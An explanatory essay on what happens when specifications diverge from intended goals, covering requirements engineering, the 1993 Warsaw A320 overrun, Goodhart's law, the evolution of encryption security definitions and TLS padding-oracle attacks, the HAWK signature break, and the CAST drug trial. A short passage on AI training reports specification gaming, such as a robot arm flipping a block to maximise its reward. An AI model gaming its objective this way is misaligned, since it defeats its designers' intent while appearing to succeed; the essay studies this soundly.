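# How research fields respond when a problem specification proves wrong, in AI and other technologies

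## Specifications, proxies and three responses to a wrong one

A specification is a written or formal statement of what a system must achieve. It can be a safety rule, a laboratory test, the statement of a theorem, or an AI system's reward function, which is the formula for the number that training maximizes. The intended goal is what the people who wrote the specification wanted, whether or not they succeeded in writing it down. Sometimes the two differ, and a system passes every check its makers set while doing something they did not want. Cryptographers, drug regulators, carmakers, bank supervisors and nuclear engineers ran into this problem before AI developers did.

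The gap often arises because people can rarely measure what they want directly. They instead write the specification in terms of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, as an exam mark stands in for what a pupil knows. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that designers can describe fairly precisely which tiles of a picture contain a traffic light, but that for many other tasks they struggle to express the nuances of their intentions mathematically. How much harm the gap does then depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a person, firm or algorithm searches for whatever scores best under the specification.

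Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the builders made what the specification describes, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes the right thing. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, argues that a computer could in principle do much of the verification, given precise enough statements, because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. Validation stays subjective because it rests on judgements about the real world, over which people may disagree. It still requires a person in the algorithm-discovery method that *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes. The proof checker Lean tests each proof against the problem statement, but someone has to confirm that the statement matches what the field means by the problem.

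### The S, K and R scheme

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave these ideas a logical form in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. Their scheme has three parts, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, defines after the paper. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain assumptions, K, are statements about how the world behaves anyway, with or without the machine. A specification, S, is something engineers can implement directly and that helps to bring the requirement about. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which applies the scheme to AI agents, writes the relation between them as

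$$S, K \vdash R$$

The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from S and K together. S alone is not enough, because a machine controls only its own switches and signals, while the customer cares about effects beyond them.

Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses a lift to show this. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor. The controller can only switch a motor and read a sensor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Once the motor is off, the car coasts up another 8 inches. If the specification S is "switch off the motor when the sensor comes on", the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches, it stops nearly four inches too high, even though the program contains no error.

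That failure lies in K. An error can also lie in the implementation, when the program does not satisfy S; Jackson attributes the failures of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to fairly simple programming mistakes. It can lie in S, if an engineer writes down the wrong sensor, so that a program that satisfies S still stops at the wrong floor, even in a well-understood building. R may also misstate what the customer wanted, and checking the formula cannot reveal this because the formula takes R as given. In everyday use, "specification" covers everything people wrote down, including R, so a "wrong specification" can mean a fault in any part except the implementation.

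Errors in K are easy to miss because a true assumption can become false later. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a proof that S and K yield R remains valid when the world changes, but can't be applied if the change makes K false. The paper recommends monitoring assumptions where possible, such as those about sensor error or response times. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the scheme to machine learning, using the example of a car that must stop at pedestrian crossings. Detecting the crossing and braking are enough for safety only if the crossing is visible.

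Deliberate cheating is a different problem from a wrong specification. A laboratory that falsifies a result has not met the specification, and a better specification would not stop it, though inspections and penalties might. Someone who exploits a gap in the specification, knowingly or by accident, has met it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The distinction is not always clear. One of their examples is a student who copies homework answers, which most teachers would call cheating. Still, S, K and R do not include motives, and a specification can fail badly when everyone involved is honest.

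### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. According to a synopsis from the University of Bielefeld, the pilots could not activate any braking system for nine seconds after touchdown, and the wheel brakes took 13 seconds to take effect.

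Besides wheel brakes, an airliner has thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Both are dangerous in flight, so designers want them locked in the air and available on the ground, but no sensor detects "on the ground" directly. Easterbrook explains the problem with a simplified aircraft whose reversers unlock when the wheels turn. The A320's designers used two proxies, wheel speed and the load on the landing-gear struts.

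| Part of the scheme | On the A320 | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| R | Spoilers and reversers work on the runway and stay locked in the air | Failed for nine seconds |
| K | An aircraft on the runway promptly loads both main struts, or at least spins up the wheels on both sides | False |
| S | Release the spoilers if both main struts compress or the wheels on both sides exceed 72 knots; release the reversers if both struts compress | Met |
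| Implementation | Sensors and flight computers | Worked as designed |

The wet runway, which accounts of the accident often blame, explains only half of it. The tyres slid on standing water instead of spinning up, so the wheel-speed test failed. The strut test failed because the aircraft landed fast and banked. The crew had added airspeed after a warning of wind shear, and they put the right wheels down first to counter a crosswind. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes and the wheels only 7.3. Each strut needed about 6.3 tonnes to compress. Leyman estimated that even with the wings level, the spoilers would have stayed shut for about four seconds. Open spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, but the spoilers could not open without that weight. The left gear registered contact 1,525 metres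 along a 2,800-metre runway.

Software was only one factor in this accident. The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first and listed the aircraft's design as a further influence. Leyman, a former A320 landing-gear engineer, modelled the landing, changing one factor at a time. Without the braking delay, the aircraft stops in 2,745 metres, just within the 2,830 he took as available. It also stops in time, in 2,225 metres, if the crew keep within the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, partly because a slower aircraft compresses its struts at once. He concluded that there was little use in isolating a single cause.

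The false assumption was about physics, which nobody could change, so the fix had to go into S. The investigators asked Airbus to study an emergency override. Leyman heard from informal contacts that Lufthansa first advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus then added logic to shed part of the lift at touchdown. Regulators' documents confirm the new logic. Phased lift dumping, as it is called, opens the spoilers partway when only one main gear is on the ground. *Safety First* (2010), published by Airbus, explains that the pilot must also have selected reverse thrust on at least one engine. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, in *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997), dates the first Airbus bulletin on the function to January 1995. France's Direction Générale de l'Aviation Civile, in *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)*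 (1996), gave operators twelve months to activate it. The American Federal Aviation Administration, in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), also allowed twelve months, until March 1999, five and a half years after the crash. It estimated the cost at $1,020 per aircraft. The French and American directives don't mention Warsaw, but both describe the circumstances of that crash, delayed deceleration in a strong crosswind or on a contaminated runway.

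Airbus had to amend the spoiler logic again, this time to account for lever positions rather than water or weight. In some later overruns and hard landings, pilots had left the speed-brake or thrust levers in positions that the conditions for opening the spoilers did not allow for. The 2010 revision tolerates those positions.

The opposite error occurred at Hamburg in 2008. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that one main wheel of another Lufthansa A320 briefly touched the runway, and the flight controls switched to "ground" mode while the aircraft was still in effect airborne. That halved the aileron movement available to the pilots, and a wingtip struck the ground. The fault concerned roll control, not spoilers, so it is not evidence against the Warsaw repair. But it does show that designers cannot simply loosen the test for "on the ground", because a looser test more often wrongly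 detects a landing in the air.

### Goodhart's law

Weather and speed happened to produce a landing at Warsaw that the assumption did not cover. The problem gets worse when a person or an algorithm is searching for high scores, which is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later and better-known wording is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

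A stronger search can make a test less reliable even if the gap between the test and the goal stays the same size. Suppose that one design in ten thousand passes the test without meeting the goal, and that these designs score higher than any sound one. An engineer who tries ten designs has about a one in a thousand chance of encountering a bad one, so the test is a good guide for her. A program that tries a million designs will encounter about a hundred, and since it keeps the top scorer, it will almost certainly keep a bad one.

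A strong search also reaches cases unlike the ordinary ones in which people learned to trust the proxy, and the proxy may be less reliable there. For example, exam marks track knowledge well among pupils who study the subject, but less well among pupils who study only past papers.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the same thing in AI training. When a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that the designers did not intend, while a poorer algorithm may miss it and end up closer to what they wanted. In one of their examples, a robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's underside flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They trace many such cases to assumptions the designer never thought of. In the scheme's terms, strong optimisation amounts to searching for places where K is false.

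Goodhart's law has exceptions. When the specification is right, a stronger search gives better results. Krakovna and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. But nobody can be sure in advance whether their specification is right. Researchers have since studied the effects of optimizing imperfect rewards mathematically.

### What a field can do

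Once the gap is known, three responses recur, and the A320 supplies an example of each.

- **Redefinition** replaces or amends the specification itself. Phased lift dumping did this.
- **Containment** keeps an imperfect specification and limits the harm it can do. Lufthansa's advice on flaps, if Leyman's contacts were right, left the braking logic alone and made the dangerous landing less likely.
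- **Measurement of failure** estimates how often, or by how much, results that meet the specification miss the intended goal. Airbus calculated that spoilers opening during a bounce, just as the logic allowed, were the root cause of 15 to 20% of hard landings.

Fields often use the three responses together. Measurement alone doesn't fix a wrong specification, but without it a field has little basis for choosing between an easy precaution and a difficult redesign.

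The other two responses are to defend the specification and to abandon the problem. A field that defends its specification argues that it is right as it stands or that the alternative is worse. Airbus did this after Hamburg, saying that limiting control movement at touchdown keeps pilots from setting off oscillations. The German investigators found this understandable but still asked for a review. As an example of a problem that may have to be abandoned, Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so the customer must either pay for different equipment or drop the requirement.

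Four questions make cases from very different fields comparable:

1. What did people specify, and what did they want?
2. Who found the gap? It may have been the authors of the specification, an outside critic, an accident investigator, or an optimiser that exploited it.
3. Which response came first?
4. Did the repaired specification fail in its turn, which is called recurrence, and if so, was it through the old gap or a new one?

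## Encryption and its changing definitions of security

Cryptographers define security mathematically and then try to prove that a scheme meets the definition. Encryption is a convenient first case because users wanted outsiders to learn nothing from intercepted messages, and anyone can compare the definition with that goal. Theorists have strengthened the definition several times since 1982, but the standards that software follows have changed much more slowly.

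### Functions that outsiders cannot invert

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, but only the receiver, who holds a matching private key, can decrypt it. This requires a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without some secret. The best-known example is RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The public key consists of an exponent $e$ and a number $n$, the product of two large primes. A sender turns the message into a number $m$, divides $m^e$ by $n$ and sends the remainder as the encrypted text, or ciphertext. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover $m$ without the two primes, and at first "secure" meant little more than this.

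Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, thought this too weak. A function can be hard to invert for most numbers but easy for the few that encode English sentences. It can also hide a message as a whole while revealing facts about it. Their 1982 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compares this to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends still recognise the person, and strangers can see height and hair colour. One of the paper's examples hides a number $x$ as the remainder of $g^x$ after division by a prime. Nobody knows a fast way to recover $x$, but a quick test shows whether $x$ is odd or even.

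The inventors of RSA designed a way to play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Richard Lipton found that an opponent could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden, without decrypting them.

A correct proof of security could still fail to cover the messages people send. Michael Rabin had shown that inverting his variant of RSA, which squares the message modulo $n$, is as hard as factoring $n$. His argument supposes that someone owns a device for finding square roots modulo $n$. The owner picks a random number, squares it and feeds in the result. Each such square has four roots, so half the time the device returns a root that is neither the chosen number nor its negative, and the owner can compute a factor of $n$ from the two different roots. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that this requires a device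 that works on random numbers. A device might instead work only on real messages, which are a tiny fraction of all numbers. It would return the same message the owner had squared, which doesn't help with factoring, and if the owner squared any other number it would almost certainly return nothing. The owner could then read everyone's messages and still be unable to factor $n$. Rabin's theorem therefore protected messages only if they were spread densely among the possible numbers.

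### The two-message game

Goldwasser and Micali replaced "hard to invert" with a much stricter test. In its usual modern form it is a game:

1. The attacker sees the public key and picks two messages of equal length, $m_1$ and $m_2$.
2. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the ciphertext, called the challenge.
3. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

The attacker's advantage measures how much the ciphertext helps:

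$$\text{Adv} = \bigl|\Pr[\text{guess } m_1 \mid m_1 \text{ encrypted}] - \Pr[\text{guess } m_1 \mid m_2 \text{ encrypted}]\bigr|$$

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always guessing correctly gives 1. An attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. A scheme passes if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length as keys get longer. Because the attacker picks the messages, the test does not depend on what people write to each other, and it covers a one-word order to buy or sell as well as a long letter.

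RSA in its original form fails, as does every other deterministic public-key scheme, meaning one that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker can use the public key to encrypt both messages herself and see which result matches the challenge, so her advantage is 1 regardless of key length.

Encryption therefore has to involve chance, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number modulo $n$. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies by a published number that is not a square modulo $n$. The receiver can tell squares from non-squares by using the factors of $n$, and Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody else could. The ciphertext was much longer than the message, since every bit became a number about as long as the key.

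Goldwasser and Micali also gave a second definition, semantic security, which seems closer than the guessing game to what users worry about. It requires that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, she could have computed without it. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme that passes the guessing-game test is semantically secure. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) later gave a simple proof that the two definitions are equivalent. The game is still a proxy for what users want, but an unusually good one, because it is provably equivalent to a definition closer to that goal.

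### Attackers who can ask questions

The theorem holds only for the attacker that Goldwasser and Micali described, a "passive line-tapper" who listens and computes. A real attacker can also send her own ciphertexts to the receiver and watch how the receiver reacts.

In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined a version of the game in which the attacker may have any ciphertexts she likes decrypted before she receives the challenge. Cryptographers nicknamed this the lunchtime attack, after someone who uses a colleague's decryption machine while the colleague is out. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let her keep requesting decryptions after she receives the challenge, for any ciphertext except the challenge itself. Security against this attack, called an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, remains the usual standard for public-key encryption.

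The bit-by-bit scheme fails the 1991 version of the definition. An attacker can multiply a ciphertext by a random square to get a different ciphertext of the same bit, then submit it for decryption. The scheme was no weaker than before, but the earlier definition did not let the attacker submit ciphertexts.

| Definition | What the attacker may do | An attack it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to invert (1976) | See a ciphertext and try to recover the whole message | Learning one fact about the message |
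| Two-message game (1982–84) | Also choose two messages and see one encrypted | Sending altered ciphertexts to the receiver |
| Lunchtime attack (1990) | Also have ciphertexts decrypted before the challenge | Submitting altered copies of the challenge |
| Adaptive attack (1991) | Also have ciphertexts decrypted afterwards, except the challenge | Timing how long decryption takes |

Few practitioners acted on this. The early schemes that met the new definitions were too slow to use, and the attack seemed far-fetched because it appeared to require a machine that would decrypt whatever a stranger sent it.

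### PKCS #1 v1.5 and twenty years of countermeasures

In November 1993, two years after Rackoff and Simon's paper, the company RSA Data Security published version 1.5 of its encryption standard, PKCS #1. Under this standard, the sender adds random padding to the message in a fixed format before encrypting it with RSA, so encrypting the same message again gives a different ciphertext. Netscape then used the standard in SSL, the protocol for secure web connections that later became TLS. The browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server, and both sides derived their keys from it. If the padding was wrong after decryption, the server returned an error message.

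In 1998 Bleichenbacher showed, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, that an attacker can eventually decrypt any message by querying a server whose error messages reveal only whether the padding was right. His tests took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. Researchers had often treated chosen-ciphertext weaknesses as only theoretical because they imagined a device that returns complete decryptions. Bleichenbacher's attack needed just one bit per query, which some ordinary web servers revealed. The SSL documents had not clearly specified which errors a server should report, and implementations differed. When Hal Finney checked three servers for Bleichenbacher, two of them revealed whether the padding was right.

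Bleichenbacher recommended changing the specification. Version 2 of PKCS #1 already contained a different padding method, OAEP, designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. The designers of TLS kept the old format for compatibility and tried to contain the problem by hiding the server's reaction to bad padding. Under TLS 1.0, published in 1999, a server that received bad padding was to carry on with a random secret, so that the connection would fail later and in the same way as any other bad connection.

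The TLS 1.0 rule did not specify what to do when the padding was right but the version number inside was wrong, and in 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa built a new attack on that omission. The designers revised the countermeasure in TLS 1.1, and in TLS 1.2 they offered two alternative procedures, each with variations. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, note that the passage on the attack grew longer and more complicated with every version.

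Nobody had checked on a large scale whether servers followed it until November 2017, when Böck and colleagues tested them with slight variations of the 1998 attack. They found 27 of the 100 most popular domains vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal, and 2.8% of the top million. They call these rough estimates, since their scanner missed some vulnerable servers, wrongly flagged others, and did not look for timing differences. Facebook was certainly vulnerable, because they were able to sign a message with its private key. Facebook patched its servers within a week. A further test, which withheld some of the messages that normally follow, showed that the patched servers still reacted differently to bad padding, and Facebook had to patch them again.

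Böck and colleagues think the overall share of vulnerable sites was only 2.8% because OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, had implemented the countermeasure correctly. The share was 27% among popular sites, which more often ran equipment from the vendor F5, whose products had several variants of the flaw. The countermeasure worked, but every vendor had to implement it correctly on its own, and several had evidently never tested for a famous attack. Some users could not fix the flaw at all, because Cisco had stopped supporting one line of devices that could open connections only by the vulnerable method. Cisco's own website appeared to run on these devices.

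Dropping the old format had also become less disruptive by then. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told the researchers that about 1% of its connections still used RSA to send the secret. Removal might have been harder in 1999, when this was the normal method. On their website about the flaw, *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young nevertheless blame the decision to keep the vulnerable modes and add countermeasures, which left implementers with rules too complex to follow reliably.

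TLS 1.3, published in 2018, no longer lets a browser send the secret encrypted with RSA. The browser and server instead agree on a fresh secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The designers made this change early in drafting, before the scans, so the survey did not cause it. Bleichenbacher's attack was one motive. Another was forward secrecy, which prevents someone who records traffic and steals the server's key years later from reading it. Microsoft notes in a comparison of the two versions that every public-key exchange in TLS 1.3 has this property. RSA key transport could not provide it, however carefully vendors implemented it.

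The new specification did not protect everyone who adopted it. In 2015 Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky had shown that an attacker could use a vulnerable older server against TLS 1.3 connections if both used the same RSA key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, extended its ban on RSA key exchange to TLS 1.2 only in July 2026, 28 years after Bleichenbacher's paper. In the standard that made this change, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*, Aviram (2026) observes that variants of the attack have appeared every few years because the countermeasure is hard to implement.

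### The replacement's faulty proof

OAEP, the padding method that TLS never adopted, also had problems. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994. It mixes the message with random data so that, roughly speaking, nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing its contents. An attacker who had such ciphertexts decrypted would then learn nothing new. Cryptographers trusted the scheme because they believed the accompanying proof covered adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks.

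In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 security proof for OAEP. The proof works until the attacker receives the challenge, a ciphertext whose contents she does not know. She might then be able to alter it into another valid ciphertext, so the proof had ruled out only the lunchtime attack. Shoup also proved that no argument of the usual kind could close the gap for trapdoor functions in general. He proposed a modified version, OAEP+, with a complete proof, and showed that the original is safe with RSA when the exponent is 3. Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern then proved the same for RSA with any exponent, using algebraic properties that other trapdoor functions may lack. The deployed scheme did not have to change, but the new theorem was specific to RSA and gave a weaker numerical guarantee.

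In the same year, Manger described a chosen-ciphertext attack on OAEP as standardised in version 2.0 of PKCS #1. It needs only a little over $\log_2 n$ queries, or about a thousand for a 1,024-bit key, compared with roughly a million for Bleichenbacher's attack. It works when a server reveals which step of decryption failed, which Manger thought implementations were likely to do. Whereas Shoup had found an error in a proof, Manger's attack again exploited a difference between the mathematical scheme, which either returns a message or rejects the ciphertext, and a program that rejects it in several distinguishable ways.

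### What a computer gives away

A program that always returns the same error can still leak information. The definitions treat decryption as a function that takes a ciphertext and returns a message or a rejection. A physical computer also takes time, draws power and leaves traces in its memory cache, and an attacker can sometimes measure these side channels. Bleichenbacher described a timing side channel in 1998. If a server checks a signature only after accepting the padding, a slow reply means that the padding was right.

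Two decades later, Ronen, Gillham and colleagues found in *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT* that most of the TLS implementations they examined were still vulnerable to new forms of the attack, despite the effort that had gone into countermeasures.

A security proof covers the mathematical function, not the machine that computes it, so a side channel does not contradict the proof. Theorists can widen the definition of security, and in 2004 Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a model in which computation itself leaks information. But they still have to specify how much leaks and in what form, and a new measuring technique may invalidate those assumptions. Programmers mostly rely on containment, writing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is.

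### The dispute over provable security

By the early 2000s cryptographers routinely called schemes with such proofs "provably secure". The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized the phrase in "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", which they circulated in 2004. A typical proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Koblitz and Menezes objected that outsiders take the phrase as a guarantee, when the proof is only conditional and may rest on a definition of security that omits real attacks. They also distrusted the proofs themselves, because they are long and few people check them. One of their examples was OAEP, whose proof had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years.

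Their most practical objection was that a valid proof can guarantee almost no security at a given key length. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who breaks a scheme in $T$ steps can factor $n$ in $2^{40} \times T$ steps. If factoring $n$ takes $2^{80}$ steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least $2^{40}$ steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Engineers who choose key lengths by the difficulty of factoring are therefore assuming that the scheme is about as hard to break, which nobody has proved.

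Oded Goldreich, a theorist who had helped build the field's foundations, responded in 2006 with the essay "On Post-Modern Cryptography". He considered the criticism philosophically confused and based on a misunderstanding of what theoretical work had achieved. In his view, precise definitions and rigorous proofs separate modern cryptography from the older habit of trusting a design until someone breaks it, and a reader who takes a conditional theorem for an absolute one has misread it.

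The two sides also disagreed about idealised proofs such as OAEP's, which treats a hash function, an ordinary scrambling routine, as if it were perfectly random. Goldreich had co-written a paper showing that some schemes are secure under this idealisation but insecure with every real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes thought those schemes too contrived to worry about, so although they were critics of provable security, they were more willing than Goldreich to accept such proofs.

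PKCS #1 v1.5 is good evidence for Goldreich's side. Rackoff and Simon's definition covered Bleichenbacher's attack seven years before he published it, and a standards body that had insisted on a proof against that definition would have had no grounds to approve the format. The later history of OAEP supports Koblitz and Menezes. Computers can now check long proofs and would catch an error like the one Shoup found in its proof, but a machine-checked proof can still have a faulty statement.

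Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, suggest treating a security claim as a scientific theory, which stands until an observation refutes it. They recall protocols that expert committees had studied for years and declared secure, but for which attacks appeared after deployment. The weaknesses had little in common except that they were missing from the models. Usually the security proof and the attack were both sound but concerned different things. The drawback of this view is that users can never treat a security claim as final, though twenty years of TLS countermeasures suggest that this was already true.

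### HAWK and a wrong hardness assumption

A reduction can also fail because the mathematical problem turns out to be easier than experts believed. In the scheme from the previous section, the definition of security is the requirement R, the algorithm is the specification S, and the hardness assumption is part of K. With RSA, the faults were mostly in R, or in programs that leaked more than R allowed for. HAWK is an example of a fault in K.

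HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, and by 2026 it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. Its security depended on the assumption that it is hard to recognise when two lattices, regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions, are the same shape seen from different angles. In a February post on NIST's forum, *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, Mattsson (2026) listed this assumption and the scheme's lack of maturity as its disadvantages.

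In July, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) showed that a hidden symmetry in the particular lattices HAWK uses lets an attacker work in about half as many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis work at Anthropic, whose AI model Claude helped find the attack. The estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for HAWK-512, a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024. No computer can perform $2^{108}$ operations, but Straznickas and Weis recovered a key for the smaller HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July.

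The designers could have kept HAWK by making its keys larger, but it would then have been too inefficient to compete, according to one of them, Léo Ducas. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team, which was aiming for maximum efficiency, "went one step too far". The designers had applied optimisation pressure themselves by cutting the safety margin to match their best estimate of the problem's difficulty. Ducas added that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the underlying mathematics still stands. Straznickas and Weis's result is consistent with that last point, since they identify related number systems in which the symmetry does not arise.

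Larger keys, which are slower to use and take more space, can repair a wrong hardness estimate but not a wrong definition. A longer RSA key would barely have hindered Bleichenbacher's attack, which never tries to factor $n$. Researchers can also express an error in a hardness estimate as a number of operations and compare it with the remaining security margin. They had no such number for the wrong definition until Böck and colleagues counted vulnerable servers.

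HAWK had another fault, which belongs in neither category. Its specification claimed that the scheme, without any additional safeguards, had BUFF security, a set of protections beyond resistance to forgery. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this claim. Several of the BUFF definitions already covered attackers who register public keys they made themselves, but HAWK's reference software hardly checks such keys, so the scheme did not meet those definitions.

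## Drug trials that relied on substitute measurements

Doctors want patients to live longer or feel better, but that can take years to observe, so many trials measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it as something that does not measure clinical benefit directly but is reasonably likely to predict it, as quoted in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) by AACR, an association of cancer researchers. Doctors who suspect that a surrogate misleads them usually have to count deaths to find out, whereas a cryptographer can sometimes find a gap in a definition by thinking about it.

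A surrogate can make a trial much smaller as well as faster. Suppose that a share $p_1$ of patients on placebo have some event, and a share $p_2$ of those on the drug. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. If 10% of patients on placebo die within a year and the drug prevents a quarter of those deaths, $n$ is about 2,000. If the researchers instead count patients whose heart rhythm improves, and 20% improve on placebo and 70% on the drug, $n$ is about 12. The smaller trial also costs far less and may take only weeks.

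### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, 8 to 15% of Americans who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that a disturbed heart rhythm had caused them. Many survivors had extra heartbeats, which are early contractions of the heart's lower chambers, and often did not notice them. Those with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. An extra beat can also set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. This suggested that suppressing extra beats would save lives.

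The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats well. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats were harmless. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

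Nobody had shown that such drugs prevented deaths, and one small British trial had suggested that they might cause them. Cowley and colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. In the sixth week, severe arrhythmias occurred in 2 of the 24 patients still available in the drug group and 13 of the 34 in the placebo group. By then, nine patients in the drug group and one in the placebo group had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that the investigators still concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, too late for the deaths to serve as a warning.

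The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute decided to test the belief directly. It began with a pilot study of 500 patients, according to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The pilot was large enough to show that doctors could recruit patients and adjust their doses, but too small to reveal any effect on deaths. The institute planned to enrol 4,400 patients in the full trial, which began in June 1987.

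Before randomisation, each patient tried the drugs in an open trial period. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug continued. The investigators then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. This selection provided the most favourable test of the belief, because the drug had already suppressed extra beats in everyone assigned to take it. It did not bias the comparison, because the placebo patients had also responded to a drug during the open period.

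In April 1989 the trial's independent safety board looked at the interim data and found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, the average follow-up was ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
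|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, and most of the additional deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, whose early results looked neutral. They stopped that part of the trial in August 1991, after 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, against 3 of 660 without it.

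### How a drug can improve the surrogate and harm the patient

A drug's total effect on deaths combines its effect through the surrogate, here extra heartbeats, with its effects through all other paths. Counting extra beats measures only the first. In the placebo group, 16 of 743 patients (2.2%) died of arrhythmia. Even if suppressing extra beats had prevented all of those deaths, a drug that killed more than 2.2% of patients in other ways would still have done net harm.

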